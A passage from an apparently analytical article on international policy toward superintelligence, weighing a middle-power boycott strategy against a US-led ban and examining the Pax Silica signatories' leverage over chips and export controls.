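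Forethought's strategy assumes that someone can control superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. If they are right, neither American promises nor a stronger economy would protect a middle power, and even an expensive boycott might be worth trying. Leicht himself thinks threatened countries might use their leverage if they felt they had no other choice. For now, few leaders seem that frightened. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence. Those lawmakers do not control their governments' trade policy, however. Miotti now asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and help build the international agreement.

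### The Pax Silica countries

The countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration in November 2026 are a good test case for the middle-power plan. The nine signatories besides the United States have about 15% of the world's output and a fifth of its people, most of them in India. If all nine switched to the plan and persuaded Germany and the Netherlands to join, they would meet both of its targets. With Japan and South Korea among them, they would also control most of the world's advanced memory and much of its chip-making equipment.

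But these countries have just agreed to nearly the opposite. Tseng reports that the declaration they signed calls for joint efforts against economic coercion and supply chain disruptions, and the middle-power plan would use both against the United States. Japan could still change its mind, since the declaration is only a statement of policy. The UAE and Qatar probably wouldn't, because they want American chips and, during a war with Iran, American protection. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign the declaration, but both took part in the coalition's first summit in December 2025.

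The same ties would help if Washington wanted a ban. The signatories have promised to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology, and several already depend on American licences for their chips. A president who had agreed to a ban with Beijing could ask them to apply the ban's export controls to holdouts. They would want compensation for lost sales and a say in the rules, and Taiwan would want protection from China's veto. The negotiations would be difficult, but the suppliers could restrict exports together without confronting both superpowers.
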